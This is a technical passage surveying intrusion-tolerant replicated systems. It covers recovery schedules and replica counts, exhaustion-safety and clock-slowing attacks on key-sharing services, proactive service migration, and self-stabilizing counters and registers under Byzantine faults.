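With only four replicas, the payment service stops whenever one replica reboots while another is faulty and silent. Castro and Liskov's measurements did not include these stoppages because all their replicas were healthy.

Sousa simulated a group of four replicas, each of which spent 10 of every 100 time units in recovery. When an attacker captured one replica every 100 units, the group had too few working replicas 7.17 percent of the time. During that time, a service would either pause and be unavailable or keep running with two replicas out of action, one more than it was built to tolerate. When the attacker was ten times slower, the group had too few working replicas 0.66 percent of the time.

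### Two more replicas for each one in recovery

To avoid both outcomes, the group needs spare replicas. Let k be the largest number of replicas that recover at the same time. A quorum can then count on fewer replies than before, because f replicas may be faulty and k others may be rebooting:

q ≤ n − f − k

Two quorums must still share at least f + 1 members:

2q − n ≥ f + 1

Substituting the largest permitted quorum gives 2(n − f − k) − n ≥ f + 1, or

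n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1

For f = 1 and k = 1, the system needs six replicas and quorums of four. If C is faulty and D is rebooting, the other four can still decide. Any two quorums share at least two members.

Each recovering replica adds two to the number of replicas required, while each Byzantine one adds three, because a recovering replica is silent and cannot send conflicting votes. In Garay's synchronous model, a silent cured node added only one because the others could recognize its silence immediately. Without a known limit on message delays, replicas cannot tell a rebooting replica from a slow one.

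### How long a full cycle takes

Replicas recover in groups of k, one group after another. If TD is the longest time a recovery takes, the time TP between two scheduled recoveries of the same replica must satisfy

TP ≥ ⌈n/k⌉ × TD

TD must include the time a replica needs to fetch missing data and rejoin the voting. If a recovery takes longer than TD, more than k replicas may be unavailable at once and the service may pause, but it will not make a wrong decision as long as no more than f replicas are faulty. Operators who can accept regular pauses could instead restart all the replicas together and need only 3f + 1 replicas.

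The table gives the number of replicas, with the number of groups in brackets.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | 6 (6) | 8 (4) | 10 (4) | 12 (3) |
| f = 2 | 9 (9) | 11 (6) | 13 (5) | 15 (4) |
| f = 3 | 12 (12) | 14 (7) | 16 (6) | 18 (5) |

With six replicas and recoveries of 150 seconds, a full cycle takes at least 900 seconds. An attacker who captures a replica just as its recovery begins might keep it until its next recovery ends, 900 + 150 = 1,050 seconds later. The system is therefore safe only if a second capture takes at least that long.

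The largest improvement comes from recovering replicas two at a time instead of one. For f = 3, this takes two more replicas and reduces the number of groups from 12 to 7. Sousa points out that adding a single replica can make matters worse. With 15 replicas instead of 14, the number of groups rises to 8 and the system tolerates no more faults. The cycle always has at least three groups, and reaching three requires recovering k ≥ 3f + 1 replicas at a time, which takes at least 12 replicas even for f = 1.

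Raising f does not always let a group withstand a faster attacker, because a larger group takes longer to restore. When replicas recover one at a time, raising f by one adds three replicas, which lengthens the cycle by three recovery times. Suppose recovery takes 150 seconds and the attacker captures a replica every seven minutes. With six replicas, the attacker has 1,050 seconds and can make three captures, but the group tolerates only one. With nine, it has 1,500 seconds and can make four captures, but the group tolerates only two. Adding more replicas while still recovering one at a time doesn't help, because each increase in f gives the attacker another 450 seconds, enough for one more capture. Fourteen replicas recovering in pairs would be enough, because the attacker can make three captures in the 1,200 seconds it then has, and the group tolerates three.

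### Four replicas against six

Sousa measured the effect of the extra replicas by simulating a service with parameters from Castro and Liskov's experiments. One client sent a request, waited for 2f + 1 replies and then sent the next. Each recovery took 43 seconds, and each replica recovered every 260 seconds.

With six replicas, the average request took about 50 milliseconds however often the attacker struck. With four, the average rose as attacks became more frequent, and exceeded 3 seconds when the attacker captured a replica every 300 seconds. Longer recoveries raised this average even more. In a second set of runs, with one capture and one recovery of each replica every 1,000 seconds, four replicas averaged about 1.5 seconds per request when a recovery took 10 seconds and about 18 seconds when it took 150 seconds. With six replicas, the average again stayed near 50 milliseconds.

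In the simulation, ordering and executing a request always took 41.5 milliseconds. The rest of each average is time spent waiting for enough replicas to return, so a real client would see normal service interrupted by long stalls rather than uniformly slow service.

The difference was smaller in the same comparison for f = 2, between seven replicas and nine. Seven replicas can tolerate one fault and one recovery at the same time, so they stall only when two are faulty while a third recovers.

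The simulations slightly favor the larger groups because they use the same ordering time for every group size, even though larger groups exchange more messages. They also assume an attacker that strikes at regular intervals, close to the fastest rate the system is meant to withstand. Against a slower attacker, the benefit of the two extra replicas would be smaller.

### Restoring a replica that misbehaves

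Under a fixed schedule, a captured replica stays in place until its turn to be restored. Until then it can flood the network, and the other replicas can't stop it even if they notice. In *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues therefore let replicas report each other. A replica reports a detection when it has proof of a fault, such as a message that no correct replica would send. It reports a suspicion when it has only inconclusive evidence, such as a missing message that the network may have lost.

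Unscheduled recovery requires reports from f + 1 different replicas, so the f faulty replicas cannot force a healthy replica out unless at least one honest replica also reports it. However, if a faulty replica misbehaves towards only one honest replica, there may be too few reports to trigger recovery, and the faulty replica stays until its scheduled recovery.

A replica recovers immediately if f + 1 replicas report detecting a fault in it. At least one of them is honest and has proof, so the replica is already one of the f faulty replicas that the group can do without. If some of the f + 1 reports are only suspicions, the replica may be healthy. Restarting it immediately could take a second healthy replica out of service while another is in its scheduled recovery, so it has to wait for a reserved slot.

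Sousa and colleagues reserve ⌈f/k⌉ slots before each scheduled group, enough for f replicas to recover. Each slot lasts TD, so the cycle becomes

TP ≥ ⌈n/k⌉ × (⌈f/k⌉ + 1) × TD

With six replicas, f = 1 and k = 1, a reserved slot before each scheduled recovery doubles the cycle from 900 to 1,800 seconds. Suppose two replicas report suspicions about replica 2 at 800 seconds into the cycle. Replica 3 is in its scheduled recovery from 750 to 900 seconds, so replica 2 takes the reserved slot that starts at 900. Without that slot, replica 2 would wait until its next scheduled recovery, at 2,250 seconds. If another suspected replica has already taken the slot at 900, replica 2 gets the one at 1,200.

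A protected subsystem in each machine keeps a copy of the timetable and processes slot requests in the same order as the other subsystems, so that no two replicas take the same slot. It also runs the scheduled recoveries, over a separate network with known delays.

Reserving slots for reactive recovery shortens attacks that are detected, but it lets an attacker who avoids detection keep a replica for up to 1,950 seconds instead of 1,050.

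### The firewall experiment

Sousa and colleagues tested the combination on a replicated firewall for critical infrastructure, such as the local network of a power substation. Every replica checks each incoming message against a security policy. Protected components sign the message once f + 1 replicas have approved it, and the computers inside the network accept only signed messages.

This firewall needs fewer replicas than the payment service because its replicas do not have to agree on an order. It needs only f + 1 correct replicas to remain when f are faulty and k are recovering, so n ≥ 2f + k + 1. For f = 1 and k = 1, the minimum is four replicas, and with reserved slots the cycle takes 4 × 2 × 150 = 1,200 seconds.

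The 150 seconds came from a test of 300 recoveries, the longest of which took 146 seconds. Copying a clean 1.7-gigabyte disk image took about half the time, and starting it took about the other half. Each recovery used one of several images with different passwords and system versions, so that an attacker could not simply repeat the previous break-in.

Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, measured the firewall over a complete 20-minute cycle. With no faults, recoveries reduced the traffic through it by at most 8 percent. With one replica crashed throughout, the firewall kept working while the others recovered. Without the spare replica, it would have stopped during each recovery.

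In another experiment, a captured replica flooded the internal network with 90 megabits of traffic a second. With scheduled recovery only, legitimate traffic fell from 5 megabits a second to as little as 2.45, and the attack lasted from second 50 until the replica's turn to be recovered at second 300. With reactive recovery, legitimate traffic fell to 3.67 megabits a second for one second and then returned to normal. The comparison was fair to the scheduled system, because it ran without reserved slots and so reached the captured replica 150 seconds earlier than it would have with them. However, the one-second disruption is a best case, because the flood consisted of unsigned messages, which every other replica could see and recognize as proof of a fault.

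### Moving the service to a clean machine

Rebooting and copying disk images accounted for nearly all of the firewall's recovery time. Zhao (2008), in *Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems*, proposes doing this work in advance on a pool of standby machines. In each round, f standby machines take over from f replicas. The replaced machines then reboot, and receive clean hard drives if necessary, while the service continues. Four rounds replace all 3f + 1 replicas.

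The primary may be faulty, so the decision to migrate cannot depend on it alone. When a replica's own timer runs out, it works out which f replicas should leave, picks the f most recently cleaned standby machines, and sends its choice to the others. Once 2f + 1 replicas have made the same choice, the group orders the migration like a client's request, so every replica takes a checkpoint at the same point in the sequence of requests.

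One replica then sends the full data to each new machine, and the others send only a digest. The new machine starts work once it has 2f + 1 matching digests and the data match them. Clients switch to the new machine after f + 1 replicas notify them of the change, and then ignore messages from the old machine, even if an attacker still controls it.

Zhao tested this with four active and four standby machines on a 100-megabit network. With keys changing every 15 seconds and at most 10 seconds for each migration, the window of vulnerability was 2 × 15 + 4 × 10 = 70 seconds. Throughput fell by at most 10 percent when the service held less than 1 megabyte of data. Castro and Liskov's window was 4 minutes with a 30-second reboot, but the smaller of their file systems held 205 megabytes, so the two results are not directly comparable.

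The amount of data matters more for migration than for rebooting. A rebooted replica checks its own copy and fetches only the pages that differ, while a new machine must fetch all the data. Sending 205 megabytes over a 100-megabit network takes at least 16 seconds, more than the 10 seconds allowed. In Zhao's tests, even 5 megabytes took longer than 10 seconds when eight clients were using the service.

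Zhao also calculated the gain in availability, but did not measure it. Suppose one of four replicas is faulty and silent. It is equally likely to leave in any of the four rounds, and the service stops during every round before that, so it is down for an average of 1.5 rounds. If a round takes 40 seconds with a reboot, the service loses an average of 60 seconds from a 210-second window, or 29 percent. If a round takes 10 seconds without a reboot, it loses 15 seconds, or 7 percent. Migration shortens these interruptions, but two additional active replicas would prevent them.

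The design relies on a trusted manager, which Zhao assumed but did not build, to clean the standby machines and check their health. Attackers can also break into the standby machines, and the scheme works only if they do so much less often than with active ones.

Coordinated rounds do avoid a problem with separate fixed timers, which can send too many replicas into recovery at once if heavy load makes recoveries take longer than expected. Zhao's replicas restart their migration timers only after a round has finished, so the rounds spread out instead of overlapping. In *Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Zhao and Zhang (2009) also set the interval while the system runs, using the measured load and the availability the user requires. In both versions, the window of vulnerability grows when migrations slow down, including when an attacker causes the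 delay.

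## Why recovery needs a clock the attacker cannot slow

A recovery schedule works only if every recovery starts on time and finishes within the limit TD. An attacker who can delay either step gains time to capture another replica. Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo (2005), in *How Resilient are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?*, argue that no fully asynchronous system can guarantee that the number of faulty nodes stays within f while it runs, because message delays, computing times and clock errors have no upper bound there.

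### Running out of correct nodes

Sousa, Neves and colleagues (2006), in *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, treat correct nodes as a resource that an attacker uses up. For every possible run of a system, let Texec be the time the run lasts, and let Texh be the time from its start until more than f nodes are faulty at once. The system is exhaustion-safe if

Texec < Texh

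in every possible run, so that each run ends before the attacker exceeds the limit. A system without this property may still work correctly, for instance if the attacker never uses the nodes it holds, but its designers cannot guarantee that it will.

If the payment service has four replicas and no recovery, and the attacker captures one replica a month, Texh is two months. The service is then exhaustion-safe if it exists only for a six-week sale, but not if it has to run for years, even on a network with perfectly reliable timing.

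In an asynchronous system, even the six-week service fails the test. The attacker works in real time and holds two replicas after two months. The service works in steps, and the asynchronous model sets no bound on how long a step may take. Six weeks' work can therefore take ten weeks under this model, and the attacker then exceeds the fault limit before the work is done. The same argument applies to any attacker who is certain to capture f + 1 nodes within some fixed time, however long.

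Periodic recovery keeps postponing Texh. But if recovery runs on the same asynchronous system, it may start late and its steps may take arbitrarily long. For example, the attacker could capture D in January and C in February, while D is still waiting for its recovery.

The proof is short because it follows almost directly from the definitions. The result alone might not worry an engineer, since nobody expects a reboot to take a month. Sousa and colleagues accept that when faults are accidental, designers can estimate how long a run will last and build a system that behaves, with high probability, as if it were exhaustion-safe. Such estimates are much less useful against an attacker, who can deliberately cause an unlikely run.

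### The difference from the consensus result

The impossibility theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson is only about consensus, in which nodes must agree on one value, and it treats the number of faults as given. The exhaustion result applies to every task, including those that don't need consensus, and is about whether the number of faults will stay within the limit the designers assumed.

The usual ways around the consensus result therefore don't help here. Randomized protocols can reach consensus, but their coin flips neither slow the attacker nor give recovery a deadline. Sousa and colleagues point out that failure detectors, which use timing to report crashed nodes, also make consensus possible but leave the system as exposed to exhaustion as one that never needed consensus.

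### Slowing the clocks of a key service

In 2004, Marsh and Schneider described the Cornell Data Exchange (CODEX), a service for storing secrets. Its servers hold shares of a private key, any f + 1 of which reveal the key, and renew them with APSS, the asynchronous protocol of Zhou and colleagues. CODEX is designed for an attacker that controls at most f servers at any one time. Renewals, which can be only a few minutes apart, are meant to stop the attacker from collecting f + 1 matching shares.

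Sousa describes an attack that defeats this protection. The attacker breaks into f + 1 servers, one after another, and slows each server's clock. Copying the shares at this stage would be pointless because renewals still take place between break-ins. Once all the clocks are slow, the attacker returns to the same servers one at a time and copies their shares before the next renewal. It can then reconstruct the private key and read both the secrets stored on those servers and any that clients submit later.

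Suppose CODEX runs on four servers with f = 1 and renews its shares every ten minutes. If the attacker makes the servers' clocks run a thousand times too slow, the servers wait almost seven days between renewals. In that time, the attacker can steal two shares without ever controlling two servers at once.

A server also begins a renewal when another server notifies it, as Sousa confirmed by reading CODEX's code. The attacker therefore has to block these notifications or slow every server's clock. Blocking them by splitting a group of four servers into two disconnected pairs for several days would probably stop the service and alert its operators, so slowing every clock looks more dangerous.

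The attack stays within CODEX's stated assumptions, because the asynchronous model allows clocks to run at any speed and messages to arrive late as long as they eventually get through. CODEX therefore depends on the unstated assumption that its clocks keep roughly to real time. Operators might detect the slow clocks by comparing them with an outside time source, but the safety of the key would then depend on that source, which is also not part of the model.

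The argument is weaker against COCA, the online certification service that preceded CODEX. COCA also renews its shares with APSS, but it restores the servers' code and data as well, and it assumes that the attacker compromises at most f servers in each window of vulnerability. The window is defined by events, from the start of one recovery to the end of the next. Sousa argues that slowing the clocks respects this limit, because the attacker can let a recovery take place between break-ins and a server with a slow clock still counts as correct under the asynchronous model. However, when the attacker returns to copy the shares, it compromises f + 1 servers in a single window, which exceeds the limit. The attack therefore does not break COCA under its stated assumption, but it can make the window so long that the assumption is no longer realistic.

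Zhou and colleagues claim that APSS resists denial-of-service attacks. This holds for the renewal itself, which produces correct shares however late its messages arrive. But according to Sousa, they acknowledge that defining the window by events instead of elapsed time may give attackers an advantage.

Cachin and colleagues' asynchronous renewal protocol has a similar gap between its model and its implementation. In the model, each server keeps time by sending itself a message over the network and counting how often it arrives, so an attacker who delays messages also controls the server's clock. For implementation, however, they start each period with an external clock and require that intruders cannot influence it. Sousa objects that this requirement contradicts their claim to need no timing assumptions.

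### The dispute over the watchdog timer

Castro and Liskov acknowledge that their recovery system depends on timing. They call the limit on faults within a window an unavoidable synchrony assumption, and they also rely on the protected watchdog timer. Software could reset such timers on some hardware at the time, so they recommend a physical switch to prevent this. Sousa accepts that the protected timer defeats the attack on CODEX.

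He objects that starting a recovery on time does not ensure that it finishes on time. The recovery monitor runs as an ordinary task on an asynchronous system, so it may take arbitrarily long, and in the worst case the recovery never finishes. He also criticizes Castro and Liskov for not explaining how they protect the connection between the timer and the monitor, since an attacker who could break it would disable recovery.

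One of Sousa's examples is unconvincing. He suggests that an attacker could delay recovery messages by corrupting the part of the operating system that receives them, but the recovering replica restarts with a clean operating system before it needs those messages. Network delays are a more serious problem because the safety margin in Castro and Liskov's timer setting allows only for ordinary overload.

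Castro and Liskov guard against such delays with an alarm that replicas raise when another replica's recovery takes too long. Sousa replies that an attacker who can slow the clocks can delay a recovery and prevent the alarm at the same time. Castro and Liskov assume the watchdog timer is protected, but they do not specify which clock the replicas use to time each other. If it is an ordinary clock, the attacker would have to slow it on every honest replica that might raise the alarm, and keep it slow through that replica's own restarts. That is harder than the attack on CODEX, but the attacker could still try it one replica at a time.

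Much of the disagreement is about what the system promises. Castro and Liskov guarantee correct service if at most f replicas become faulty within the window, however long it lasts. Sousa's criticism does not refute this guarantee, but it shows that nobody can know in advance how long the window will last during an attack. The published windows of 2 to 10 minutes therefore apply only under normal conditions. Sousa also claims that in a hostile environment like the internet, the system is in practice no more resilient than PBFT without recovery. That seems too strong, because the attacker would have to keep delaying recoveries until it had captured a second replica, without any administrator intervening.

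### A separate subsystem for recovery

Sousa and colleagues propose dividing the system in two, an approach they call proactive resilience. The ordinary service can remain asynchronous and exposed to attack. A small, protected subsystem starts and completes the recoveries, with known limits on its computing times, message delays and clock errors.

Each machine contains a module of this subsystem, isolated from the operating system either by software or by running on its own hardware board. If recovery needs only local information, as when a machine with no data to restore reboots from a clean disk, the module can work alone. If the machines have to exchange information, as in share renewal, a private control network connects their modules. One module signals the others to start when its clock shows that the next recovery is due.

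Let TP be the longest time between two successive starts. Let Tπ be the longest delay between the first module starting and the last, and TD the longest time that recovery takes after that. The subsystem then restores every captured node within TP + Tπ + TD. If the attacker needs at least Texhmin to capture f + 1 nodes, the system is exhaustion-safe provided that

TP + Tπ + TD < Texhmin

To see why, suppose that more than f nodes were faulty at some moment. The subsystem would already have restored any node captured more than TP + Tπ + TD earlier, so the attacker must have captured all the faulty nodes since then. The attacker would therefore have captured at least f + 1 nodes in less than Texhmin, which contradicts the assumption about the attacker.

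The subsystem guarantees how fast nodes recover, but the attacker's speed is still an assumption. The proof also assumes that captures do not become faster as the attacker gains more nodes, but they might, because machines often share flaws. The attacker may be stronger than the designers assumed, which Sousa considers a fundamentally unsolvable problem, though making the replicas different from one another reduces the risk.

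### The prototype

Sousa and colleagues built a prototype of the subsystem that renews shares. It ran on 500 MHz Pentium III machines that used a real-time operating system and were connected by a 100-megabit control network. They timed 65,535 renewals in each configuration. With six machines, the average renewal took between 19 and 23 milliseconds, depending on how many stolen shares the system had to tolerate, and the slowest took 27.4 milliseconds.

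They allowed 30 milliseconds for each renewal and calculated how often the six machines would have to renew their shares against two attackers, one that steals a share every second and one that steals a share every minute. In the table, f is the number of current shares the attacker can hold without learning the secret, and the overhead is the proportion of time spent on renewal.

| f | Slowest renewal measured | Longest interval, one theft a second | Overhead | Longest interval, one theft a minute | Overhead |
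|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8 ms | 1.9 s | 1.6% | 119.9 s | 0.03% |
| 3 | 25.4 ms | 3.9 s | 0.8% | 239.9 s | 0.01% |
| 5 | 27.4 ms | 5.9 s | 0.5% | 359.9 s | 0.01% |

Sousa concludes that the prototype can tolerate any number of intrusions, as long as they come no faster than one a second. This rate applies only to the theft of shares. Restoring a whole machine takes far longer, up to 146 seconds in the firewall experiment. The intervals were calculated from measured renewal times, not observed in real attacks, and a future renewal could take longer than the slowest of the 65,535 measured.

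A higher f protects the secret better against theft but makes it easier to destroy. With six machines and f = 5, reconstructing the secret takes all six shares, so losing one share destroys it. With f = 1, the secret survives the loss of four shares.

### The cost of the extra trust

The subsystem needs more protection than the three components in Castro and Liskov's machines. It needs guaranteed processor time, trustworthy recovery code and, for share renewal, a network that nobody else can read or slow down. In the prototype, the modules ran on the same processors as ordinary programs, so only software separated them from an attacker who had taken over the rest of the machine.

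If this separation failed, an attacker who captured a single module could deal false values and ruin the secret, because the prototype's renewal procedure omits the checks that Herzberg and colleagues use against dishonest dealers. The control network could also give the attacker a route to the other modules.

Sousa and colleagues also assume in their proof that no module ever crashes. They outline how a group could tolerate some crashes by electing a new module to send the start signal and using failure detectors to avoid waiting for crashed modules. Both methods work within the subsystem because its message delays have known limits, but the paper leaves the details to future work.

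A private control network with guaranteed delays is likely to cost more between distant sites than within one building, which discourages operators from spreading the replicas out. Restoring a full replica can also require fetching missing data, not just exchanging a few small numbers. If the replica fetches that data over the ordinary network, an attacker can delay the transfer, and recovery is no longer guaranteed to finish by the deadline TD.

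### What is possible without the subsystem

Castro and Liskov note that their system with recovery needs no synchrony assumption to match PBFT's original guarantee of safety with at most f faults over the system's whole lifetime. Recovery can still help in an asynchronous system, because it removes accidental faults and defeats attackers who cannot delay it, but it cannot guarantee that the system tolerates more than f faults in total.

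A trusted clock can be outside the computer system. Castro and Liskov considered having administrators carry out the recoveries, but rejected this as impractical because they wanted to restore replicas every few minutes. Against an attacker who needs a month to compromise each replica, however, weekly recovery is enough, and an administrator could do it by hand. The attacker cannot slow the administrator's calendar, and the administrator can check that each recovery has finished.

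## Returning to correct behaviour from an arbitrary state

Every recovery schedule depends on an estimate of the attacker's speed, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose the attacker captures both C and D before either recovers, changes the balance on both from 100 dollars to 10,000, and leaves. All four replicas now run the right program, but the balance is 100 dollars on two of them and 10,000 on the other two. Restarting them does not help, because a recovering replica accepts any state that f + 1 = 2 replicas report, and both balances meet that threshold. The replicas' logs and request numbers may also be inconsistent. PBFT's guarantees apply only to runs that start from a correct state, so the service may stay broken after the attacker leaves.

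### Convergence and closure

Self-stabilization, which Dijkstra introduced in 1974, consists of two properties, convergence and closure. Convergence means the system reaches correct behaviour from any starting state, within a bounded or expected finite time and without outside help. Closure means it then continues to behave correctly until another fault disturbs it. *Optimal Self-Stabilizing Mobile Byzantine-Tolerant Regular Register with bounded timestamps* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2018) describes self-stabilization as a way to recover from any number of Byzantine nodes, provided their malicious actions last only a finite time. Such faults are called transient faults.

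If all faults are transient, stabilizing can be easy. *Synchronous Counting and Computational Algorithm Design* (Dolev, Heljanko and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of nodes that receive a common clock pulse and have to number the pulses identically. Every node can copy node A's counter and add one, so all the counters agree after one round, whatever they held before.

If A is permanently Byzantine, it can keep the counters from ever agreeing by sending each node a different number in every round. The honest nodes also cannot distinguish an honest node with scrambled memory from a malicious one, since both send wrong values. Ordinary agreement protocols don't solve this, because they require the nodes to start together and have the correct round number. A node executing round 2 cannot interpret messages from a node executing round 7.

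Agreeing on the round number is therefore a basic task for such systems. In synchronous counting, all honest nodes must end up with the same counter, which rises by one in each round and returns to zero after reaching a fixed limit.

### Four nodes that have lost count

In the smallest version, the counter has only the values 0 and 1, so the honest nodes have to alternate between them in step. Take four nodes, of which one may be faulty. In every round, each node sees four values, including its own, and follows a rule from Dolev and colleagues:

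- If at least three of the values are 0, it switches to 1.
- If at least three are 1, it switches to 0.
- Otherwise, it flips a coin and takes the result as its new value.

Suppose A and B hold 0, C holds 1, and D is faulty. If D sends 0 to A and 1 to the others, A sees three 0s and switches to 1. B and C see two of each and flip coins. With probability ¼, both coins give 1 and the three honest nodes agree. D could instead send 1 to everyone, which makes all three flip. Their coins match in two of the eight possible outcomes, so the probability of agreement is again ¼. Any other choice by D makes agreement more likely.

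D also cannot make the rule switch one honest node to 0 and another to 1. A node sees three 0s only if at least two honest nodes hold 0. Then at most one honest node and D can report 1, so no node can see three 1s.

Once A, B and C hold the same value, each sees at least three copies of it whatever D sends. All three then switch to the other value and keep alternating, which is the closure property. They take at most four rounds on average to reach a common value. Dolev and colleagues give a general bound of 1/p + 1 rounds, where p is the chance of enough matching coins, so their bound here is five. The extra round matters in larger groups, where enough nodes may match to make the others match one round later.

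The rule works for any n of at least 3f + 1, with "at least three" replaced by "more than (n + f)/2". But when n is exactly 3f + 1, all 2f + 1 honest nodes have to match by chance, and the attacker can keep the probability of this as low as (¼)^f per round. The bound then grows to 17 rounds for 7 nodes, 65 for 10 nodes, and more than a million for 31 nodes, which would take about 12 days at one round a second. The delay comes from the number of faults, not the size of the group. If 31 nodes had to tolerate only one fault, a small majority of the coins would be enough, and the bound would be less than four rounds.

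Nodes can also count without coins. Dolev and colleagues used a program that solves large logical formulas to search for fixed rules for f = 1. They proved that no such rule exists for four nodes with two internal states each. With three states the nodes always agree within seven rounds, and with four states within five. The three-state rule fits in a table of 81 entries, small enough to build into a chip. But four nodes with three states already allow about 10¹⁵⁴ candidate rules, so the search soon becomes impractical for larger groups.

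### From exponential to linear time

Counting is at least as hard as ordinary agreement. Suppose a counting algorithm stabilizes within t rounds, where t is even. To agree on 0 or 1, each node starts in the state it would have in a correctly counting group whose counter shows that node's input. After t rounds, all honest nodes show the same value. If they all had the same input, they were counting correctly from the start, so they show that input again after t rounds because t is even. The known lower bounds for agreement therefore also apply to counting, which requires at least 3f + 1 nodes and, without randomness, at least f + 1 rounds.

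Nodes can also obtain a counter by running an agreement protocol on their current counter values. Lenzen and Loss (2026) explain in *Early-Stabilizing Counting* that nodes that already agree have to keep their value, and that otherwise any common value will do. Getting the nodes to start the protocol at the same time is difficult, but researchers have found several ways around this.

An early randomized algorithm by Dolev and Welch needs only three states per node, but its stabilization time grows exponentially with f, like that of the coin rule. In 2006, Daliot and Dolev published an agreement protocol that works from an arbitrary state without a common pulse and relies only on message delays eventually being bounded. Dolev and Hoch reduced the time needed for deterministic counting to one proportional to f.

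One simple method is to start a new run of an agreement protocol in every round. Any run that begins after the transient faults have ended works correctly, so the counters are correct once the first such run finishes. However, each node has to take part in many runs at once. If a run lasts 30 rounds, 30 runs overlap, and the nodes do as much work in every round as one complete run requires.

Ben-Or, Dolev and Hoch used shared random coins to achieve constant expected time regardless of f, but their method needs private channels and a lot of communication. More efficient ways of producing shared coins rely on secrets that the nodes receive in advance, but Lenzen and Loss point out that a transient fault could reveal those secrets.

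*Near-Optimal Self-Stabilising Counting and Firing Squads* (Lenzen and Rybicki, 2016) divides the nodes into two halves that count separately, and uses the two counters to decide when the whole group starts an agreement run. Each half builds its counter the same way, splitting repeatedly until it reaches single nodes, which can count alone. If fewer than a third of all nodes are faulty, then fewer than a third are faulty in at least one half, and that half provides a reliable signal. The nodes do not know which half is reliable, so they read both counters. A filter prevents honest nodes from acting on conflicting readings of the counter in a half with too many faulty nodes.

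| Algorithm | Stabilization time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dolev and Welch | Exponential in f | Time |
| Dolev and Hoch | Proportional to f | Many agreement runs at once |
| Ben-Or, Dolev and Hoch | Constant on average | Private channels, heavy communication |
| Lenzen and Loss | Proportional to the faults actually present, plus one | Time still rises with the number of faults |

Earlier work on deterministic algorithms had concentrated on memory and node counts. Lenzen, Rybicki and Suomela (2015), in *Towards Optimal Synchronous Counting*, combined linear time with few states but fell slightly short of optimal fault tolerance. They achieved it later that year in *Efficient Counting with Optimal Resilience*.

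Lenzen and Loss's algorithm finishes early when few nodes are faulty, even though the nodes do not know how many are faulty. A group of 1,000 nodes that tolerates 333 faults but has only two would stabilize in time proportional to 3 rather than 334. Lenzen and Loss argue that this also stops faults from accumulating. A node whose memory has been scrambled by a stray error counts against the limit until it recovers, as a cured node does after a mobile attacker leaves it. If an error scrambles a different node in each round, a recovery time of 334 rounds leaves 334 nodes out of step at the same time, which exceeds the limit, while a recovery time of ten rounds leaves only ten.

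### A register that bears mobile faults as well

Unlike a counter, which can restart from any number, a storage service has to return the value that a client wrote. Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues built a register that tolerates f mobile faults and recovers after transient faults have corrupted the state of every server. In their model, all the mobile faults move together at fixed intervals, and servers know when the faults move but not which servers were faulty.

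Each time the faults move, every server sends the others the last three values it holds and accepts only values that enough servers report. If the faults move every 2δ, where δ is again the longest message delay, f faulty servers and f cured ones spread false values, so 2f + 1 matching reports are enough. If the faults move every δ, the servers cured in the previous interval may still be spreading false values too, so the threshold rises to 3f + 1. A read takes 3δ and needs even more matching replies.

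| Faults move every | Reports a server needs | Replies a reader needs | Servers | Servers for f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2δ | 2f + 1 | 4f + 1 | 6f + 1 | 13 |
| δ | 3f + 1 | 6f + 1 | 8f + 1 | 17 |

When f = 2 and the faults move every 2δ, the register that can recover from an arbitrary state needs 13 servers, compared with 11 for the register described earlier, which cannot. Against the faster attacker, both need 17. Bonomi and colleagues call their counts optimal, but the proof assumes that a cured server may send wrong answers for up to 2δ, so it does not rule out a design that needs fewer servers because it repairs them sooner.

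A transient fault can also corrupt the timestamps that servers use to recognize the newest value. If the fault leaves a timestamp of one billion on the servers while the writer's counter stands at 5, the servers will treat the writer's new values as old and ignore them until the writer has made about a billion writes.

The register therefore uses only 13 timestamps, numbered 0 to 12, and returns to 0 after 12. In normal operation, the timestamps in use are close enough together for servers and clients to tell which came first. If a server finds timestamps that it cannot put in order, it discards its stored values. In the worst case, the servers hold values with timestamps 0, 1 and 2 while the writer has reached 8. The next five writes, numbered 8 to 12, look older than 0, so the servers ignore them. The sixth write is numbered 0, which clashes with the stored 0 and makes the servers discard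 their values. The register then stabilizes within four more writes, for a total of at most ten.

If no client writes after the fault, the register may never return a correct value. Bonomi and colleagues assume known message delays and physical clocks that no fault can corrupt, so their model excludes the attack on slow clocks that Sousa described.

### Recovering while the attacker is still present

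A self-stabilizing counter converges only once at least two-thirds of the nodes are following the protocol again. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) studies the case in which the attacker keeps control of more than a third of the nodes. The honest nodes' memories are intact, but the attacker can make these nodes finalize conflicting transactions (a consistency violation).

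Suppose C and D sign votes for both requests, so that A finalizes X and B finalizes Y. By comparing these votes, A and B can prove that C and D voted both ways. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden call a protocol accountable if every violation produces proof of this kind. In standard protocols, the proof identifies at least a third of the nodes as guilty. Castro and Liskov's system with recovery would struggle to meet this requirement, because it replaced most signatures with short-lived keys that can't be used to prove anything to a third party.

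When a node detects a violation, it stops the normal protocol and sends all nodes a signed copy of its log. A leader then proposes which guilty nodes to remove and which log to continue from. That log is the longest sequence of transactions found in more than half of the remaining nodes' logs. The remaining nodes vote on the proposal and wait long enough to detect whether the leader has signed two different proposals. If a leader fails, another takes over. The remaining nodes then restart the protocol from the agreed log.

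In the example, A and B remove C and D. Their logs agree only on what came before payments X and Y, so they cancel both payments and resubmit them as new requests, only one of which can now succeed.

#### How many nodes the attacker may control

With 90 nodes and a protocol that ordinarily tolerates fewer than a third, the limits are as follows.

| Nodes under the attacker's control | Most violations possible |
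|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 0 |
| 30 to 49 | 1 |
| 50 to 59 | 2 |
| 60 or more | No guarantee |

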